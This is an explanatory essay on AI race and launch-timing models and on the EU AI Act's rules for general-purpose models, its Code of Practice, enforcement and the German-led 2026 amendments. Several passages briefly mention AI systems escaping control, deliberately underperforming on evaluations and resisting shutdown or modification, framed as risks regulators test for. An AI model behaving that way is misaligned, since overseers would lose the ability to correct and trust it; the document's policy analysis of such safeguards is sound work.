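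Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing paths of research and finds that making developers liable for harm afterwards works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is a serious alternative for harms that a company can pay for. It doesn't help against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and it helps little against damage that exceeds the company's assets.

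### Why rivals cut corners

In all of these models, a single planner chooses the pace. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, m, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity (e) measures how much each team hates losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

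In the first case, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team slightly reduces its safety level, s, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/m, where m is how much skill matters. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous. The two effects balance at s = m/(en), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them or more enmity between them, and more care when skill matters more, because reducing safety then gains them less.

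The paper also solves the cases in which each team knows its own skill, or everybody's. With m = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill levels | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Development becomes more dangerous when teams know their own strength and their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. A leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead, but a leader with a big lead can be careful.

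This should worry anyone who wants AI companies to publish more about their capabilities. OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss partly to support pacing, but in this model, competitors could use the same figures to see exactly how close the race is. However, the teams in the model can't make agreements. If they could, they would need to know each other's capabilities to check that nobody was cheating. So publishing capabilities is probably more useful alongside a common limit than as a substitute for one.

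The model's most extreme assumption is that one winner takes everything and only the winner's safety matters. If several companies can share the market and customers avoid unsafe products, companies face less pressure to skimp on safety. The model also treats safety as purely a disadvantage, although some safety research makes AI more useful. It is therefore a much better guide to a race for superintelligence than to ordinary competition between chatbots.

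### When to launch superintelligence

In 2026, Bostrom returned to the question of speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time without modelling a race. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is still 33%.

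These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety research lower the risk over time, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(a + r)/(a − b)]

where p is the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, a the yearly death rate before superintelligence and b the rate afterwards. Roughly, it's worth waiting as long as another year removes more risk than the share of people who would die during that year. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch, because waiting gains little, and so does very fast progress, because the work is soon done.

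The value of a deserves a closer look. Bostrom sets it at 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But the current death rate is the 0.75% in Carlsmith's estimate, since most people alive now will die several decades from now. For a starting risk of 20%, this makes a big difference:

| Fall in risk per year of research | Best delay with 2.5% dying each year (Bostrom) | Best delay with 0.75% dying each year |
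|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | About 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The 11 years are a slight overestimate, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Even so, Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually short depends heavily on a death rate that is more than three times too high for the next few years. The finding is robust only if safety research progresses very fast or hardly at all.

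His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, so he would hurry to that point and then pause before full deployment. In his main scenarios, the pause often lasts a few months to a few years. This plan works only if the finished system is harmless while researchers study it. If the system could escape, or if its developer used it to build a more capable successor, the danger would begin before the pause.

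Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model. If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the best launch date depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one of his eight scenarios, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another they lengthen it from 1.3 to 3.2. This gives legislators a more robust lesson: a law that sets a condition for ending a pause has an advantage over one that fixes its length, like the six months in the 2023 letter, provided that the tests are reasonably reliable and someone acts on the results.

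Bostrom's most controversial assumption is that only people alive today count. Replying to a critic online, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct moral view, only that it may be part of the correct view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis supports no particular policy.

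*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes the viewpoint of humanity as a whole, so ordinary deaths don't affect the calculation. The danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is about 0.1% a year, as Carlsmith guesses, much longer delays make sense. Binder still found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

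### Where the models disagree

In Jones's model, faster growth is a reason to use AI for longer, because the yearly danger stays the same however capable the technology becomes. But in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the damage grows with capability, so faster growth is usually a reason to hold back. Their assumption seems more realistic for AI, since a system that can design better drugs can probably also design more dangerous diseases.

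Jones's and Bostrom's models also differ on how people who care less about the distant future would act. In Jones's model, such people accept more risk for the sake of wealth alone, because extinction mostly destroys things they don't value much. In Bostrom's basic model, they wait longer, because they discount the centuries of extra life that superintelligence could bring. The effect reverses if superintelligence would also make life much better straight away. So a legislator can't use a discount rate to settle the right speed without first judging what AI is likely to deliver, and when.

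The sharpest conflict is between two papers that Bostrom helped to write. In the 2026 paper, he recommends developing quickly and pausing at the end. But the 2013 model implies that teams in a close race won't take care at the end, when stopping could make them lose. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is only a few months ahead at present, so it couldn't pause alone for longer than that without losing its lead. Many of the pauses he recommends are longer, so the other leading companies would have to stop too.

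## How the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it can bind competitors all at once, which a single company cannot do. It does not limit how capable a model may be or how soon a company may train the next one. But some of its duties can delay a release, and one commitment in the voluntary Code of Practice could even stop development.

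### Which models the law covers

A general-purpose model must display "significant generality", according to the legal definition printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. This exemption became contentious after the agent incidents of 2026.

Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the Commission added a compute threshold in guidelines of July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the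 Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, reports that the Commission had first considered 10^22. Even the higher threshold is far below the compute used to train frontier models. The guidelines' examples, listed in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, have 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and fall on both sides of it.

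The threshold is only indicative. A model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is general enough, and a model above it can fall outside the law if it does only one thing. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' example of a large model that can only transcribe speech. Exempting that model is harmless, but the same exception would presumably cover a large model that only designs proteins, which might be far more dangerous than a chatbot. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition of a general-purpose model means.

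The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model through an app, a download or a programming interface (API) counts as putting it on the market, and so do some kinds of internal use. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which hardly any customer will ever reach.

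### What every developer must do

Article 53, whose official text Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, gives all providers four duties. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including leaving out works whose owners have reserved their rights. And they must publish a reasonably detailed summary of the content used to train the model.

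Developers who release a model under a free licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 53 doesn't require developers to get permission, and they can write nearly all of the paperwork while the model trains. The copyright duty is the only one that might affect capabilities, since a developer with less training data may produce a weaker model. But companies can buy licences or generate their own data, so the duty is more likely to raise their costs than to slow frontier development much.

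### Which models carry systemic risk

The stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes these capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, counting reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and how many businesses and other users the model has. A model trained with relatively little compute could therefore end up in the stricter class if it has many users.

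Suppose that a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its pretraining compute is roughly

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, training takes about 104 days and passes the threshold on day 29. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

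Article 52 gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known that it will". The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's recitals give a reason why developers should know this before training ends, which is that they have to reserve chips long in advance. The company in the example knows before training starts, so it should notify the Commission around the first day of training and can't wait until day 43. It can go on training while officials read the notice. *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, published by The Decoder, reports that an early draft of the Code of Practice would have required notice two weeks before training. Even under that draft, developers would not have had to wait for approval.

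The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and carries no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the stricter duties end once it tells the company so. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company can't postpone them by prolonging the dispute. Companies whose models the Commission has designated individually can ask for a review after six months if they have new reasons.

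### Does 10^25 still pick out the right models?

The legislators set the threshold in the Act to catch the most advanced models of the day, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that which models fall in this class may change over time. The biggest change since then has been in how much performance a developer can get from each FLOP. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a developer today could match GPT-4 with about a fiftieth of the compute it took in early 2023, and a model that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need only 2 × 10^23 now. Even at the slow end of the estimate, with a halving every 14 months, it would need about 10^24.

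Few people still worry about GPT-4, but developers will also learn to match today's strongest models with less training compute. If one of these models took 10^27 FLOP to train, developers could build an equally capable one with 10^25 FLOP about four and a half years later, and the law would not presume that the new model carries systemic risk. Training compute also doesn't account for improvements made after training. A model can become much more capable without further training if it gets more time to reason or better tools.

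However, the threshold also covers models well behind the frontier. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example would have been among the largest in the world in 2024. If it were trained with 2024 methods, it would be far behind the best models of late 2026, but its developer would still have to notify the Commission.

Whether 10^25 is now too high or too low depends on what the law is for. If the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall over time, because models will need less compute to reach that ability. If the law is meant for whichever models lead the field, the threshold should rise. The Act's definition, with its comparison to "the most advanced" models, suggests the second purpose. That is a weakness for safety, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one.

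The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. That is much faster than the 64 months from the Act's proposal to its enforcement. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. The official text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

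Raising or lowering the threshold can't fix both errors at once. Keeping it where it is and correcting individual cases seems better, and the Act allows corrections in both directions. Exempting a weak model above the threshold is the more reliable correction, because its developer has every reason to ask for it. The developer of a powerful model below the threshold has no reason to draw attention to it, so the Commission or its scientists have to find the model themselves.

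### What developers must do before release

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from developing the model. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack.

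These duties are too general for an engineer to follow, because the Act doesn't define how much testing is enough or which risks are acceptable. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter. Bengio, one of the chairs who led the drafting, also signed the 2023 pause letter.

A developer that follows the chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will judge risk. The developer divides each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The developer also has to estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next tier. It must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before release and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission.

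Four risks are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large groups of people or of important decision-makers

For each risk, the company works out how the model could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers should try to bring out everything the model can do and guard against it deliberately underperforming. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

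The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards and assess the risk again. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, signatories commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. This commitment covers training and internal use as well as releases.

Before releasing a model, the company writes a Model Report that justifies releasing it. The report includes test results and random samples of the model's output. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems in that work. This should give the AI Office some warning of recursive self-improvement. The AI Office gets the report by the day of release. If the company is acting in good faith, it can send a shorter version first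 and the full report up to 15 business days later.

After release, the company keeps watching for problems. The chapter turns the Act's vague "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
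| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

### Who signed the Code

Signing the code is voluntary. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports 26 first signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters (safety, transparency and copyright), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

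Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs argued in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act requires. The second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, risk tiers or a deadline of two weeks before release. But the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, so someone has to spell out what that involves, and Meta can still propose another way to meet the same duties.

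The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either by early 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All of these companies still have to obey the Act when they offer a model in the EU. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while the others must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The AI Office was also lenient with signatories for a year, until August 2026, treating those that hadn't yet put the whole Code into practice as acting in good faith.

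CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely. Most leading Western developers have now signed it, but their signatures are little evidence of how well they follow it.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

As Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported, the Commission could begin to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Four articles contain its main powers:

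| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state the purpose and set a deadline |
| Article 92 | Test a model itself or send independent experts, with access through an API or to source code | Other information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Request compliance or safeguards, or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; a request for safeguards also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
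| Article 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach is intentional or negligent, and the company has had a chance to respond |

The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request under Article 93, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. Before making such a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers safeguards in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Most cases will probably end this way, since it is faster for both sides than a fine, which the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

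Three per cent of yearly turnover is about 11 days of sales. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If a fine were the only sanction, a company that expected a long delay to cost it more than 11 days of sales might prefer to release its model and pay. The power to have a model withdrawn makes this much riskier, because the company could also lose the European market.

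The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when its AI Office sent developers requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the letters in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. He thinks the letters show that it now expects developers to have used the first year to prepare.

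*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests, most of them companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. The Commission didn't name the recipients when it told Euractiv about the requests, as reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so it is unclear whether the biggest frontier companies were among them. Starting with the companies the AI Office knows least about is a sensible use of its small staff, but it also means that this round may have put little pressure on frontier companies.

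Cornelißen also reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and these tests don't appear to be a formal evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool and a
 channel for companies that build on a model to complain about its developer, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Apart from its inquiry into the agent incidents, the Commission has so far mostly collected information. It has not announced any fine, restriction or recall under these rules.

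### How long could the Act delay a model?

Most of the duties run alongside development and add little or no waiting time. The table gives rough estimates of the delays for a company that follows the Code, based on the Code's time periods. The delays can overlap, so their sum may overstate the total.

| Duty | Likely delay to release |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | None, because training continues |
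| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary (Article 53) | None to a few days, if the company prepares them during training |
| Confirm a Framework two weeks before release | Up to two weeks for a first model, usually none afterwards |
| Find outside evaluators | None if the company starts early, otherwise about four weeks |
| Evaluate the final model | Up to about four weeks, less if earlier tests are still valid |
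| Write the Model Report | Days, with up to three weeks' grace for the full version |
| Report incidents | None directly |
| Reduce a risk that the company judges unacceptable | No upper limit |
| Restrict or withdraw a model at the Commission's request | No upper limit, but only in the EU |

A company that looked for evaluators only after training, and began testing once it had found them, would lose about eight weeks. A well-prepared company would lose at most four, about a sixth of the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. The law itself causes less delay than this, because the leading companies already spent several weeks on pre-release testing before the Code existed.

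These weeks also slow AI less than they seem to. If a company trains its next model while testing the current one, a four-week wait delays every release by four weeks but doesn't change the time between releases, so capabilities grow just as fast. Testing would slow that growth only if it delayed the next round of training or took away chips and researchers that the company would have used for it.

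The commitment not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable could slow AI development. If a company finds during training that its model has reached a tier for which it has no adequate safeguards, it should stop until it has them. This is close to the conditional pacing that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, and to Carlsmith's idea of a safety check at each new level of capability.

But each company writes its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. A cautious company would stop earlier than a careless one, and would know this when it chose its tiers. In the 2013 model of competing teams, teams take less care when their rivals are close. A common set of tiers would remove much of the temptation to take less care, but the Code doesn't provide one. The AI Office could push companies towards similar standards by challenging the weakest Frameworks, though it would need good evidence that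 a company's definition of acceptable risk fails to meet the Act.

If a company withdrew a model at the Commission's request, customers in the EU's 27 countries would lose access to it. The company could still sell the model in the United States or use it to build a successor, unless it chose to fix the problem everywhere. European revenue gives the Commission considerable influence over that choice. Economic evidence is needed to judge how much the existing rules have delayed releases in practice, but nothing in the text would stop companies from developing more capable models as long as they judge the risks of their own models acceptable.

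### Is the Act too weak or too heavy?

People who want AI to slow down can fairly object that companies assess their own models. The AI Office receives the Model Report on the day of release, or even three weeks later, so it may have no time to find a mistake before millions of people are using the model. Drug regulators decide whether to approve a drug before a company may sell it.

Defenders can reply that the AI Office hears about a model months earlier, through the notification, and can ask for documents before it sees the final report. Outside evaluators provide a second opinion. A licence for every model would also need many more experts than the EU has. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the model evaluation unit has 36 people. That is about one person for each of the more than 30 developers it has to question, although only a few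 of them build models with systemic risk.

The staff shortage is a strong reason not to expect much from the Act as it stands, but it doesn't show that the rules are wrong. Hiring 100 more evaluators would be much quicker than passing a new law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that some civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, publishes the newsletter and so also has an interest in making the existing law work.

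Critics on the other side, such as Meta, think the rules are already too demanding. The cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the richest developers. A company that spends billions of euros on chips can afford a few dozen evaluators, and it needs most of the test results anyway to understand its own product.

The objection is more convincing for a developer some way behind the frontier. Once its model passes 10^25 FLOP, the developer faces much the same process as OpenAI, with a fraction of the revenue. The Code makes some allowance for this. Small and mid-sized companies can write shorter reports, and a model doesn't need outside evaluation if it is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". But the developer must know the reference model thoroughly, including its parameters, so a newcomer usually can't use OpenAI's model for the comparison, even if its own is much weaker.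 OpenAI can use its own previous model. Letting the AI Office confirm such comparisons from the confidential reports it already holds would reduce the burden on newcomers without weakening the rules for the leaders.

Few European companies train models on this scale. Most of those that complain about the AI Act build or use AI in products such as machines, medical devices and recruitment software, and for them the costly part is the separate rules for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed those rules to 2027 and 2028, as Cornelißen notes.

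## German resistance to the AI Act, from 2023 to the 2026 amendments

German governments have resisted the AI Act twice, objecting to a different part each time. In 2023 Germany opposed binding rules for the developers of large AI models. In 2026 it wanted to free industrial AI from the rules for high-risk systems, which apply to products such as machines and recruitment software. The 2023 dispute directly affected companies like OpenAI and Google, while the 2026 dispute was mostly about what manufacturers must do before they sell a product and had little to do with how fast frontier models advance. Someone can consistently want strict rules for frontier models and light ones for factory robots, or the reverse, although people often treat the two disputes as one.

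### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

In autumn 2023 the Parliament and the Council were negotiating rules for foundation models, then the usual name for what the Act calls general-purpose models. The Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers. In November, Germany, France and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer Technology.

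Under this proposal, each developer would publish a model card, a document explaining how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The cards would follow best practice among developers, so the industry would largely decide what went into them. A new governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but governments could add some later if developers broke the code. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) describes this as an interim arrangement to avoid imposing untested norms by law.

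The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to compete with the best.

Regulating applications rather than models works well for many ordinary harms. Face recognition software is harmless when it sorts holiday photographs but can be harmful when used with a police database, and the police can prevent misuse better than the developer can. The approach works badly when the harm comes from the model itself. If a model helps people to make weapons, a company that has built a tax adviser on it can't fix the model, because only the developer controls the training. A model can also be dangerous when its developer uses it internally, before anyone has built an application.

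The proposal was also odd for Germany, whose companies buy far more AI models than they build. If developers have no duties, a German engineering firm that puts an American model into a high-risk product is responsible for the model's flaws, even though it can't inspect the model.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, attributes the three governments' position to pressure from two start-ups building foundation models, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris. Both were well connected. Aleph Alpha had just announced funding of about half a billion dollars from investors that included Bosch and SAP, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. But the governments also had their own reason to protect these companies. They wanted digital sovereignty, meaning that Europe would build and control key technology itself instead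 of depending on foreign suppliers. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying added to this motive.

Critics responded quickly. Verfassungsblog dismissed the plan as lofty principles without outside checks or sanctions, which was slightly unfair because the joint paper allowed for both, though only as possibilities. On 28 November, a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter warning against dropping foundation models from the Act.

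The three countries were one country short of being able to block the law. Together they have about 47% of the EU's population, well above the 35% needed to block a law in the Council, but the EU treaties also require a blocking minority to include at least four countries.

In December 2023 the negotiators settled on the Act's present two tiers, with stricter duties for models with systemic risk. The three governments lost on their main point, because the duties are binding. But they got some of what they wanted. The documentation duty resembles the model cards they had proposed, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year.

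Germany's approval remained in doubt until the end of January 2024. The country was governed by a coalition of the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). German governments usually abstain in the Council when their ministries can't agree, which has the same effect as voting against, since only yes votes count towards the majority. The FDP, Wissing's party, thought the compromise was too burdensome for companies and too lenient on facial recognition in public places. Wissing eventually gave way, and on 2 February all 27 member states approved the text.

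In *We are at the very forefront of research*, Lüber (2025) asked Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, why the German company Aleph Alpha had no model to match those of the leaders. Kersting blamed a lack of money, saying that European developers could raise around half a billion euros and the big American companies tens of billions. He had invested in Aleph Alpha and ran a laboratory that it funded, so he had every reason to blame the AI Act if he thought it was at fault. When he spoke in March 2025, the Act's duties for general-purpose models were still five months away. The prospect of regulation can deter investors before it applies, so the timing alone doesn't rule out the Act as a cause. But a funding gap of that size is enough to explain why Aleph Alpha had no comparable model.

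### Merz and industrial AI

That coalition collapsed in November 2024. Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in May 2025 and governs with the SPD. By then German industry was complaining mainly about the rules for high-risk systems, which companies would soon have to follow. In July 2025 the heads of Siemens and SAP called for a revision of the Act. The same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Their request covered general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, which may be one reason people confuse the two disputes.

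An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a sensitive purpose that the Act lists in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. Or it may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under one of the EU laws in Annex I, which cover machinery, toys, medical devices and many other products.

A metal press might have a camera with software that stops the machine when a hand comes too close. Because the software protects people, it is a safety component. If the press needed an outside assessment, its maker would have had to meet both the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Manufacturers objected to following two sets of rules for one machine.

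Merz took up this complaint at the Hanover industrial fair on 19 April 2026. Rinke and Burger report in *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* that he promised to push, where possible, to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket". He expected AI to raise productivity and cut costs, and thought industry needed more freedom than consumer applications did. A month earlier, his government had announced plans to at least quadruple Germany's AI computing capacity by 2030.

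Merz gave the speech while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Their talks broke down at the end of April over how to treat high-risk AI in products that other safety laws already covered (Köver 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*), the same issue Merz had addressed. They reached a deal on the night before 7 May.

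Merz got part of what he wanted. The amendments removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, but not medical devices, toys or lifts. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the exemption for machinery to lobbying by Merz. A wiki is a weak source for a claim about closed negotiations, but the timing and the importance of machinery to the German economy make the claim plausible.

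### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the AI part of the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems. These are its main dates:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems with a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
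| High-risk systems in products, such as medical devices or toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one official test environment for AI in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on tools for sexual deepfakes | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

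The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. These standards turn vague duties, such as adequate accuracy, into requirements that engineers can test, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that companies would have had to prove compliance without finalised benchmarks. This is the best argument for the delay, and people who support the rules can accept it.

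For some systems, however, the delay will last beyond the new deadlines. A high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk rules. Most software changes often, so many products may lose the exemption, but a machine with a service life of 20 years could keep it for much longer.

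The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but apply to those in Section B only once legislators or the Commission have written them into the product law. The Omnibus also obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The maker of the press will therefore have one set of rules to follow, which will still include AI requirements for the camera.

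The exemption can save industry a great deal without reducing protection only if duplicate paperwork was most of the burden. If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements faithfully, protection stays about the same and manufacturers save only the cost of doing similar paperwork twice. If it writes weaker requirements, manufacturers save more but workers are less safe.

It is unclear how much the AI Act duplicated product law. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union argues that the Act adds to product law without duplicating it, because it covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. A few paragraphs later, it concedes that the rules for machinery "might lead to overlaps".

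The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component in any product. Software that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people. The high-risk rules probably no longer cover a program that schedules maintenance to save energy, but they still do if a missed repair could cause a blade to break loose.

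Köver reports that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, fears that people could be injured when machines outside the AI Act's supervision fail. BEUC also criticises a clause that lets the Commission exempt further products from parts of the Act without a new law. The Commission can do this only if the other law covering the product offers equal or better protection and overall protection does not fall, and either the Parliament or the Council can block its decision. Still, "equal protection" is a matter of judgement, and manufacturers in other industries now have a precedent to cite.

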